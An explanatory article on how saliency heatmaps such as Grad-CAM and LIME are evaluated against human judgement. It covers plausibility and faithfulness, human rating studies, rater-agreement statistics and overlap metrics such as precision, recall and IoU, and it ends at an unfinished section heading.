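# Evaluating saliency heatmaps against human judgement

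## What a saliency heatmap is and what it can be checked against

A saliency heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, shows which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output. A program scores each pixel or region of an image by importance and lays the scores over the image as colours, often with red for the highest. The *explained model* is the network whose output the heatmap should account for. People use heatmaps largely to learn whether a model gets its right answers for sensible reasons, which test accuracy alone does not show. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount a case in which the winning method of an image-recognition competition recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the horse photographs carried one, and neither organisers nor entrants noticed for years. When researchers clustered a classifier's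 heatmaps for "horse", they found four strategies, two of which detected the watermark.

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph whose dataset label is "snowmobile". ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts images into 1,000 categories, gave the right label, but the heatmap for that prediction highlighted a helmet and overlapped little with the box that marks the snowmobile in the dataset.

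This heatmap highlights the helmet rather than the vehicle, and either the model or the heatmap could be at fault. The model may have relied on the helmet, in which case the heatmap is accurate but the model is flawed, because riders do not always wear helmets and people also wear them on other vehicles. Or the model may have relied on the vehicle, and the heatmap is wrong. Someone who expects the vehicle to be highlighted will call the heatmap bad in both cases, because they look identical on the screen.

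### How a heatmap comes about

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, a method that is convenient to follow in detail and that researchers still use. They made it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that record where in the image some learned pattern appears. In late layers, the patterns are things like parts of objects. Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer, the latest point at which the network still retains information about position.

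1. Choose a class *c*, such as "snowmobile", run the image through the network, and take the raw score *y<sup>c</sup>* for that class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every number in every feature map. The gradient at row *i* and column *j* of feature map *A<sup>k</sup>*, written *g<sup>k</sup>*(*i*, *j*), is the rate at which the class score would rise if that one number rose slightly.
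3. Average the gradients over the *Z* positions of each feature map. This gives one weight per map, a measure of how much that map matters to the class:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k(i,j)$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set every negative total to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending the nearest grid values.

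Suppose the layer had only two feature maps, each two cells by two. One responds to helmets and has a 4 in its top right cell and zeros elsewhere. Its four gradients are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average to a weight of 0.5. The other responds to tree trunks and has a 3 in its bottom left cell, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 at the top right and −0.6 at the bottom left. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, leaving one hot cell over the helmet.

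Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those pixels probably belong to other categories. Without that step, their maps sometimes spread beyond the object. The grid is coarse. In the networks they used, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. The smooth edges of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from enlarging this grid and don't show fine detail. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging in step 3 and multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell, with the aim of a more faithful map.

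A heatmap is always specific to a class as well as to an image. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat when the chosen class is "tiger cat" and the dog when it is "boxer".

The plain gradient method measures each pixel's importance directly, by how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The maps are finely detailed, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-level gradient maps for different classes in one image are nearly the same.

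*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the network. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for those copies. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its importance. The snowmobile heatmap came from LIME, with 1,000 altered copies of the photograph, and Boggust and colleagues kept the top five patches that counted in favour of the prediction. Because LIME explains a prediction by pointing to patches, it can't explain one that no particular patch is responsible for. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

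These procedures measure somewhat different things, so their results differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that a heatmap means little unless its maker states those assumptions. An odd-looking heatmap may therefore be due to a fault in the model or in the method.

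### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

People may mean different things when they call a heatmap good. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field still has no consensus on what heatmaps are for.

A heatmap's *plausibility* is how well it fits what people think the evidence is, and its *faithfulness* is how well it shows what the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for models that process language and complained that many authors blurred it. For images, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, define a faithful explanation more strictly, as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Hardly any heatmap will fully meet that definition. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that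 a complete account of a network would be the network itself, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

*Usefulness* is how much a heatmap improves what a person can do, such as spotting wrong predictions or faulty models. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured one version of this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People first study a model's predictions, some with heatmaps and some without, and then try to predict its output on new images. The score is the heatmap group's accuracy divided by the other group's, so a score above 1 means the heatmap group was more accurate.

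The snowmobile example shows how faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness can differ. If the model did rely on the helmet, a heatmap that highlights the helmet is faithful but implausible. A heatmap that covers the vehicle instead looks plausible but misrepresents what the model used. Which one is useful depends on the task. An engineer deciding whether to release the model needs the helmet map, because the vehicle map would hide the defect. But a user who only wants to know whether this particular label is correct might do worse with the helmet map, because it could lead them to reject a correct label.

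The claim that the model used the helmet is an assumption, because LIME's heatmap is the only evidence for it. Boggust and colleagues suggest looking at more images of snowmobiles and helmets before concluding that the model depends on helmets to recognise snowmobiles.

A heatmap can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the nicer-looking explanations, so they will accept the right outputs and doubt the wrong ones. Their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg use this deliberately extreme example to illustrate that any correlation between how convincing the heatmaps look and how often the model is right will improve users'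 performance.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility or faithfulness should come first. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues for plausibility, because heatmaps are ultimately for people to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their position looks much stronger for anyone who wants heatmaps to find faults, since ranking by plausibility would throw out the helmet and watermark maps.

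### What people can supply, and what can stand in for them

The most direct way to collect human judgements of a heatmap is to ask people to rate it. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had annotators answer six questions about each explanation, including whether it matched how they would explain the class themselves and whether it was easy to understand. The answers to these two questions can differ, since a heatmap that highlights a dog in support of the label "cat" is clear but unconvincing.

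People can also mark the evidence with a box or an outline before they see any heatmap. This gives a *reference region*, the part of the image that a person marked, or a dataset records, as the evidence for the label. Eye-tracking gives a looser version by recording where people looked. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a model that answers questions about images with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.136, which is weak but better than the zero that random maps score.

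An experimenter can also give people a task and count how often they succeed. In another of Selvaraju and colleagues' studies, 43 crowd workers saw heatmaps for photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and had to name the kind that each heatmap depicted. They were right 61% of the time with a version of Grad-CAM sharpened by pixel-level gradients, and 44% with the pixel-level gradients alone.

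All of this costs time and money, so researchers have looked for automatic replacements:

- Regions already on file in a dataset save the marking. A program can check whether the hottest point of the heatmap falls on the object (the "pointing game"), or compute IoU, the pixels shared by heatmap and region divided by the pixels in either.
- An *automatic rater*, a program that scores heatmaps in place of people, saves the rating. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained one on their annotators' answers. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, instead asked general-purpose models that accept both images and text to give each heatmap a score from zero to five.
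- Perturbation checks leave human opinion out and test the explained model, for instance by deleting the highlighted pixels and watching whether the prediction weakens.

Recorded regions and automatic raters imitate human judgement and share its limits, so they measure plausibility. Only the perturbation checks are meant to measure faithfulness, and they do so indirectly because nobody can observe a model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Selvaraju and colleagues used one such proxy when they masked patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. Across 2,510 images, Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a popular pixel-level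 method. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, but both correlations are low, so both methods may still be unfaithful.

### One name for three tables

Many of these comparisons end in a yes or a no on each side, and researchers often summarise such pairs in a confusion matrix. In its ordinary form the table sets a classifier's answers against the truth. Suppose a model has to find the snowmobiles among 100 photographs, of which 20 show one:

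| | Snowmobile in the photograph | No snowmobile |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "snowmobile" | 15 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Model answers something else | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives |

*Precision* is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, which here is 15 out of 25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of the real snowmobiles that the model found, which is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.85. This makes the model look better than it is, since a program that never answered "snowmobile" would still score 0.80.

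Work on heatmaps uses the name confusion matrix, or the same four cells, for three tables that count different things. Distinct names keep them apart:

| Name | What it counts | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel matrix | Pixels | Highlighted or not | Inside the reference region or outside |
| Prediction-by-explanation matrix | Images | Prediction correct or wrong | Heatmap good or bad |
| Rater matrix | Heatmaps | Automatic rater approves or not | People approve or not |

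In the pixel matrix, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the reference region, and recall is the share of the region that the heatmap covers. The helmet map scores poorly on both. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) presents a similar table that sums importance values instead of counting pixels and replaces the unhighlighted area with negative importance.

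The prediction-by-explanation matrix comes from Nguyen and colleagues. The snowmobile would fall in the cell they call "misunderstood object", which is for correct predictions with bad heatmaps. Precision and recall lose their usual meaning in this matrix because neither axis is the ground truth for the other.

The rater matrix treats the human verdict as the standard. Precision is the share of the heatmaps approved by the automatic rater that people also approve, and recall is the share of the heatmaps approved by people that the rater also approves. If a person and an automatic rater both reject the helmet map, that counts as a true negative, a success for the rater, even if the helmet is exactly what the model used.

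## Asking people to rate heatmaps

The human verdicts in a rater matrix usually come from a rating study, in which people look at heatmaps and score them. The scores depend on who the raters are, what they know about the image and the prediction, what question they answer, what scale they use, and how many of them score each heatmap.

### Who rates, and what they see

A researcher can train a few raters closely or recruit many with little control. Kazmierczak and colleagues chose the first option for PASTA, their dataset of human ratings. They employed 24 people, all based in India and aged 19 to 37, taught them about deep learning and explanation methods, and met them every week to clear up confusion. They acknowledge that such a small pool can introduce its own biases.

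The study in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) had 200 participants from 21 countries and no entry requirements. Each participant saw 31 heatmaps, including an easy one meant to catch people who clicked at random. The study excluded the 2% who got it wrong.

Expertise may also affect ratings. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, suspect that machine learning researchers would judge heatmaps differently from their mostly lay participants, because researchers know how models behave. Someone who has often seen models rely on the wrong object might find the helmet map from the snowmobile photograph believable, while a lay rater would see a mistake.

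Raters also need to know which class the heatmap is for, because the helmet map looks good for "crash helmet" but bad for "snowmobile". But a rater who knows the label will look for that object and may find it in a vague map. To address this, participants in *Disentangling Hallucinations* first say which object the heatmap points to, without knowing the text prompt that produced it. They then see the right answer and assess the heatmap again.

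Sometimes even knowing the model's label isn't enough to judge a heatmap, because raters also need to know which alternative label to compare it with. Elisha and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights fur texture, which may explain why a model answered "husky" and not "shih-tzu" but is irrelevant to why it answered "dog" and not "cat". Two raters with different alternatives in mind can disagree about this heatmap and both be right.

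Raters may also score a heatmap lower because the prediction is wrong. The evidence comes from studies of text and is mixed. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants preferred word highlights made by people to highlights computed from the model's gradients, but only when the answer was correct. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports no significant difference in ratings between correct and wrong predictions. Until better evidence exists for images, it is safer to record whether each prediction was correct and report ratings for the two groups separately.

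### The question, the scale and the number of raters

PASTA covers 1,000 images, 250 from each of four datasets, and 20 explanation methods. Fourteen of the methods produce heatmaps. The other six explain a prediction by weighting named concepts, such as "wheel" or "headlight". Annotators saw the image, the model's prediction and the explanation, and answered six questions on a scale from one to five:

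| Question | What it asks | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Does this match how I would explain the class? | Plausibility |
| Q2 | Can the explanation be trusted? | Stated trust |
| Q3 | Is it easy to understand? | Clarity |
| Q4 | Would people of any age, gender, country or culture understand it? | A guess about other people |
| Q5 | How much did the explanation change after a light alteration of the image that left the prediction the same? | Stability, where a low score is good |
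| Q6 | How much did it change after a strong alteration that changed the prediction? | Responsiveness, where a high score is good |

Five people rated each of about 21,100 explanations on all six questions, which makes 633,000 ratings.

The average rating was 2.83 for Q1 and 2.82 for Q2, but 3.46 for Q3 and 3.44 for Q4. People found the explanations easier to understand than to agree with, so the same methods would have scored much higher in a study that asked only about clarity. Annotators also seem to have judged whether they could trust an explanation by checking whether it matched their own, since the averages for Q1 and Q2 were nearly identical.

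Annotators preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts on every question except Q6. Kazmierczak and colleagues think a heatmap laid over a photograph makes changes harder to notice, which helps on Q5 and hurts on Q6.

It is hard to name a best heatmap method because the ratings depend heavily on the model being explained. FullGrad, which combines gradients from the input and the intermediate layers, scored 3.50 on Q1 with ResNet-50 but 2.28 with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. LIME scored higher with the transformer (3.00) than with ResNet-50 (2.51). The ranking also depends on how the ratings are summarised. When Kazmierczak and colleagues listed each annotator's twelve favourite techniques, LIME and SHAP, which both work by altering the input, were among the most frequent entries. But on ResNet-50, LIME's average on Q1 was well below Grad-CAM's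 3.22.

Ratings on a five-point scale are easy to collect, but two people who think equally well of a heatmap may give it different scores. *Evaluating Explainable AI* therefore also analysed ratings rescaled within each user. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people to rank several heatmaps or choose the best one, but this does not show whether any of them is good.

Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one method or several. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 166 participants to one of LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, so nobody rated a heatmap lower after seeing a neater one from another method. If everyone rates every method instead, strict and lenient raters affect all methods equally.

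### How the display changes the verdict

Researchers can draw the same importance scores in several ways. To test how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues showed 90 participants Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-50. Thirty saw the maps as continuous colours, thirty as contour lines, and thirty as binary masks, which show only the regions above a threshold.

Each participant completed 60 trials. Each trial showed an outline of the object and one map drawn in nine ways, with different thresholds or colour ranges. The participant picked every version that captured the object well, or none. Zhao and colleagues showed the versions together because in early tests, when people saw one at a time, their answers varied widely and depended on the order.

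The format made almost no difference when a map overlapped little with the object, but it mattered more as the overlap grew. In the study's statistical model, a rise of 0.1 in IoU added about 0.8 accepted versions for heatmaps and 0.85 for contours, but only 0.44 for masks. People seem to use the information that masks leave out. For example, they can disregard a dim region around a polar bear in a heatmap, but a mask shows that region as either fully highlighted or not at all.

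The study also compared maps that covered too much with maps that covered too little. Maps that covered too much included at least three quarters of the object, but at most a quarter of the highlighted area lay on it. Maps that covered too little included at most a quarter of the object, but at least three quarters of the highlighted area lay on it. On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. For maps that covered too much, the average was 3.90 with heatmaps, 4.24 with contours and 2.63 with masks.

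A method that spreads its colour widely can therefore gain approval without giving people more information about the model. The same preference appears weakly in PASTA, where heatmaps tended to get lower Q1 ratings the more they concentrated importance on a few pixels (correlation −0.14). However, Zhao and colleagues found that people accepted fewer versions of a map when the colour formed a complicated pattern, especially if the map already covered too much.

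Zhao and colleagues asked only whether a heatmap fitted an object, so their results concern plausibility. Two rating studies of the same method can still reach different conclusions just because one used masks and the other used colours.

### Rating the heatmaps of wrong predictions

Most rating studies mix correct and wrong predictions or concentrate on correct ones. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) had people rate heatmaps only for wrong predictions. The heatmaps explained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained to recognise 20 kinds of animal. For each misclassified photograph, participants saw one heatmap for the true class and one for the class the model chose. They rated, from one to five, how far the heatmaps justified the mistake. The survey had 24 questions and drew about 20 to 25 responses from people who knew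 machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

The average ratings for nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38. The standard deviations were all above 1, so the gap between the best and worst method was about a quarter of the usual spread in ratings, which is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

Samuel and colleagues ran two more experiments on the same nine methods. In one, people saw heatmaps for a model's top four classes and had to pick the one for the true class, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the other, they rated whether the heatmaps for several photographs of one bird species highlighted similar parts.

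| Method | Picking the true class's map | Justifying a mistake | Consistency across birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% (1st) | 3.22 (4th) | 3.22 (9th) |
| Plain gradient | 31.7% (3rd) | 3.26 (3rd) | 3.79 (6th) |
| FullGrad | 23.7% (8th) | 3.36 (2nd) | 4.51 (1st) |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.2% (9th) | 3.11 (9th) | 3.82 (4th) |

Grad-CAM ranks first, fourth or last depending on the task. Nearly everyone praised FullGrad for consistency, but people could not use its maps to tell the true class from three others. A method that traced the animal's outline regardless of class would produce this pattern. Samuel and colleagues did not test whether FullGrad does this, and their consistency rating could not have detected it.

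Scores on the question about mistakes are also hard to interpret. A high score means that the heatmap made the error seem understandable. If the model confused two animals because of the grass behind them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, which some raters would call a good justification and others would call nonsense.

### What a trust rating cannot show

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from three kinds of model. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images with small alterations designed to mislead the network. The third combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

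Each student rated all three models' maps for 20 images, ten of clothing and ten small colour photographs. The order was random, and nobody knew which model was which. For each map, the students rated two statements from one to five: "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on photographs |
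|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

In a final side-by-side comparison, 58% found the maps from the third model the most comprehensible, 27% chose the second and 15% the first.

The students trusted the most accurate model least. They judged by appearance, and many called the first model's maps "too noisy". Their distrust could be defended because the adversarially trained models resist tampering far better, but the students had no figures showing this. Under attack, the second model still classified 67.7% of the clothing images correctly, compared with 9.5% for the first.

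Trust rose by more than a full point between Bhusal and colleagues' first and third models, but faithfulness improved little. Their perturbation check score rose only from 0.22 to 0.23 on clothing and from 0.20 to 0.24 on photographs. In PASTA, Q2 ratings correlated at only 0.03 to 0.11 with four faithfulness scores based on altering the image. These scores have weaknesses, so the low correlations don't prove that people trusted the wrong heatmaps, but they give no reason to treat trust as a sign of faithfulness.

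An average trust rating doesn't show whether people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones. To test this, a study has to include wrong predictions and measure trust in them separately. The difference may be small. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw Grad-CAM maps believed 72.4% of a bird classifier's correct predictions and 67.2% of its wrong ones.

High ratings don't show that people understood the model either. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, users rated explanations of a model's predictions on text and tabular data, then predicted what the model would do with a slightly changed input. The researchers found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly predicted any better.

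### Measuring agreement among raters

An average hides whether raters agreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement by comparing the disagreement among people who rated the same item with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement, the average difference between two ratings of the same heatmap. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the chance disagreement, the average difference between any two ratings in the set, regardless of heatmap. For numerical ratings, researchers usually square the differences so that large ones count for more. Other difference measures suit ordered scales or unordered categories.

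Suppose two people rate three heatmaps, giving the first 5 and 4, the second 3 and 3, and the third 1 and 2. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so *D<sub>o</sub>* is 2/3. The six ratings form 15 pairs, whose squared differences add to 60, so *D<sub>e</sub>* is 4. Alpha is 1 − 0.667/4, or 0.83.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance. By convention, values above 0.80 are strong and values from 0.67 to 0.80 are acceptable. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) applies this convention to ratings of emergency braking.

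Alpha also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the same two people rate three more heatmaps, all mediocre, and give them 3 and 4, 3 and 3, and 4 and 3. The two raters never differ by more than a point, and *D<sub>o</sub>* is again 2/3. But the ratings are now so close together that *D<sub>e</sub>* is only 0.53, and alpha falls to −0.25. In *LogiStory* (2026), a study of generated picture stories, thirty annotators reached an alpha of 0.60 on the visual appeal of pictures from eight methods, some of which produced similar results. For a subset of four methods, alpha rose to 0.86. A low alpha may therefore mean that raters were careless, that the question was vague, or that the heatmaps were about equally good.

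Kazmierczak and colleagues used a different measure, a weighted kappa, which also corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They compared individual annotators with the most common of the five votes and found agreement of 0.85 on Q1 and 0.73 on Q3. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote helps determine the most common one.

When people rank heatmaps, the usual measure is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Add up the ranks that each heatmap received, and let *S* be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. With *m* raters and *n* heatmaps:

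$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

If two people rank three heatmaps A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the rank totals are 4, 5 and 9. Their average is 6, so *S* is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) used W in a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each of seven artworks and two search terms per artwork, 33 participants, most with basic training in art history, marked the region the term referred to and then ranked seven heatmaps by how well they matched it. Agreement was high for concrete things, with W at 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, 0.71 for a snake and 0.62 for a left foot. It was low for "lustful" and, more surprisingly, for "Sphinx". Some participants left rankings incomplete, and Schneider filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Because these estimates follow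 patterns in the existing answers, they may have made agreement look slightly higher than it was.

The left foot example shows that people can agree and still miss something. The painting, Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*, contains three left feet: Oedipus's own, the Sphinx's in shadow, and a severed one at the lower edge. Schneider thinks most participants noticed only the most prominent one. They might therefore have ranked a heatmap lower for highlighting all three.

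### What low agreement does to later comparisons

Disagreement among raters limits how closely anything else can match their ratings. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items rather than noise. Even a perfect measure of those differences cannot have a correlation with the scores above the square root of their reliability. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the maximum correlation is 0.63. Averaging the ratings of five such people raises the reliability to 0.77 and the maximum correlation to 0.88 if their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove errors that all five share, such as a preference for broad maps.

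Disagreement among people may partly explain a weak correlation between their ratings and those of an automatic rater, or between their ratings and a faithfulness score. It also makes the human verdict depend on how researchers combine the votes. Suppose five people give a heatmap 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as approval. The heatmap passes if researchers use the most common vote, which is 5, but fails if they use the average (3.2) or the median (3). Kazmierczak and colleagues chose the most common vote because their annotators often disagreed, and they trained their automatic rater to predict it. In a rater matrix built on that choice, rejecting this heatmap would count as an error by the automatic rater, even though three of the five people scored it 3 or lower.

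## Comparing a heatmap with the region a person marked

A rating applies to one heatmap, so a researcher who changes the method or the model has to recruit raters again. If people mark the evidence in the image instead, a program can compare any number of heatmaps with the same marks. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, recommend collecting the marks before people see a heatmap, because seeing one can bias their view of what matters. Like a rating, the resulting score measures plausibility, and it depends heavily on what people marked and how the program measures the overlap.

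### Choosing the reference region

Researchers mostly use four kinds of reference region, and each can make a heatmap look better or worse than it should.

| Reference region | What it wrongly rewards | What it wrongly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Highlighted background in the corners of the box | A heatmap that follows the object closely and leaves out the corners |
| Object outline | Colour spread evenly over the whole object | A heatmap limited to a telling part, such as a dog's face |
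| Region people say they used | Heatmaps that match human habits, even if the model works differently | Valid cues that people overlook |
| Expert segmentation | Agreement with one expert's way of drawing boundaries | Differences along a blurred edge that another expert would accept |

Marking an object with a box can introduce a large error. A round object fills about 79% of the tightest box around it, so a heatmap that matched the object perfectly would have an IoU of 0.79 with the box. For a ski lying diagonally across the picture, the IoU would be far lower.

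An outline avoids this problem, but everything outside the object still counts as irrelevant. Boggust and colleagues show a photograph that ResNet-50 correctly labelled "electric locomotive", apparently because of the train tracks. Tracks are reasonable evidence for a locomotive, and a person might use them too, but they lie outside the object.

Asking people what they used could capture such evidence, though the wording matters. Mohseni and Ragan gave ten people a tablet and a stylus and asked them to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. These areas can differ, since most people would still recognise a cat with its face covered. They then trimmed every mark to the object's exact outline to remove slips of the hand, which also removed any background that someone had marked on purpose.

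Only experts can mark the region in a medical image, and few dataset creators can afford several experts per image. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, points out that a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection of chest X-rays. The radiologist had already seen the name of the finding, which a program had extracted from the written report. If the program had extracted the wrong finding, the radiologist was looking for something that might not be there.

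### Deciding which pixels count as highlighted

A heatmap gives every pixel a number, while a marked region has a definite edge. To compare them, a program usually applies a threshold and treats every pixel above it as highlighted.

Boggust and colleagues set the threshold for gradient maps at one standard deviation above the map's average, which lets the highlighted area vary from image to image. For text, they added words in order of importance until the model could make its original prediction from those words alone with 85% confidence. Another common rule, Otsu's method, tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that best separates the values into a high group and a low group.

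A researcher can also choose the threshold that gives the best score. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a chest X-ray classifier designed to be self-explaining, used a separate set of images to tune one threshold per condition for the highest average IoU with radiologists' outlines. This helps every method score well, but the score then measures how well a heatmap can fit the outlines after tuning. The coloured map a user sees may fit them less well.

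Qiu found that changing the threshold could alter a result by more than most of the differences papers report between methods. A published ranking of heatmap methods therefore means little unless the researchers state their threshold rule and apply it to every method.

### The pixel matrix

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a person has marked 20 of them. A heatmap highlights 25 pixels, of which 15 fall inside the marked region.

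| | Inside the region | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not highlighted | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The four counts are the same as in the earlier table of snowmobile photographs, but here they are pixels in one image. Precision is 15/25, or 0.60, so 60% of the highlighted area lies on the marked evidence. Recall is 15/20, or 0.75, so the heatmap covers three quarters of that evidence. IoU divides the shared pixels by all the pixels that are highlighted, marked or both:

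$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{15}{15 + 10 + 5} = 0.50$$

Pixel accuracy also counts the 70 pixels that are neither highlighted nor marked, which brings it to 0.85. As with the snowmobile classifier, this is less impressive than it looks, because an empty map would score 0.80. If only two pixels were marked, an empty map would score 0.98, so accuracy is a poor measure for small regions. An empty map has a recall and IoU of zero, and its precision is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero.

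Some overlap would also occur by chance. The region covers a fifth of the image, so a map that highlighted 25 pixels at random would be expected to place 5 of them inside it. The heatmap placed 15 there, three times as many. If the person had marked 80 pixels instead of 20, the random map would have an expected precision of 0.80, higher than the heatmap's 0.60 in the example. A precision score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the region covers.

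Now suppose the researcher raises the threshold so that only the 10 hottest pixels remain, and all of them lie inside the region.

| Threshold | Highlighted | Inside the region | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Stricter | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IoU has not changed, although the first version spills into the background and the second misses half the evidence. The reason is that IoU depends on precision *P* and recall *R* together:

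$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1$$

The right-hand side is 2 for both thresholds. Many other pairs of precision and recall give the same result, so a researcher can't tell from IoU alone what kind of error a heatmap makes. The F1 score, which also combines precision and recall, doesn't help because it can be calculated from IoU and is 0.67 in both rows. Researchers should report precision and recall separately, along with the threshold and the size of the region. Low precision is often the more interesting result for someone looking for faults in a model, because it may mean the model relies on the background.

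The size of the predicted box also limits IoU, however well the box is placed. Qiu notes that if the predicted box has ρ times the area of the marked box, IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ. In Qiu's tests on chest X-rays, the typical Grad-CAM box had 2.8 times the area of the marked box, which limits IoU to 0.36. A low IoU may therefore mean that the heatmap is in the right place but too coarse.

*Shared Interest*, the system that Boggust and colleagues built, uses precision, recall and IoU under other names. If *S* is the set of highlighted pixels and *G* the set of marked pixels, the three scores are:

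$$\text{Saliency Coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|} \qquad \text{Ground Truth Coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{IoU Coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

The heatmap in the example has a Saliency Coverage (precision) of 0.60, a Ground Truth Coverage (recall) of 0.75 and an intersection over union of 0.50. Users can combine these scores to find particular kinds of heatmap in a large collection. A heatmap with high precision and low recall covers only part of the object, such as a dog's face, while one with low precision and high recall covers the object and its surroundings, such as a cab and the street. Boggust and colleagues use the scores, along with whether the prediction was correct, to define eight patterns of model behaviour.

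In an early use of the pixel matrix, Mohseni and Ragan compared LIME heatmaps for Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, with their participants' marks on 100 photographs. Precision was 0.39 and recall was 0.58. In one photograph of a cat, two of the highlighted patches did not touch the cat.

### Scores that need no threshold on the heatmap

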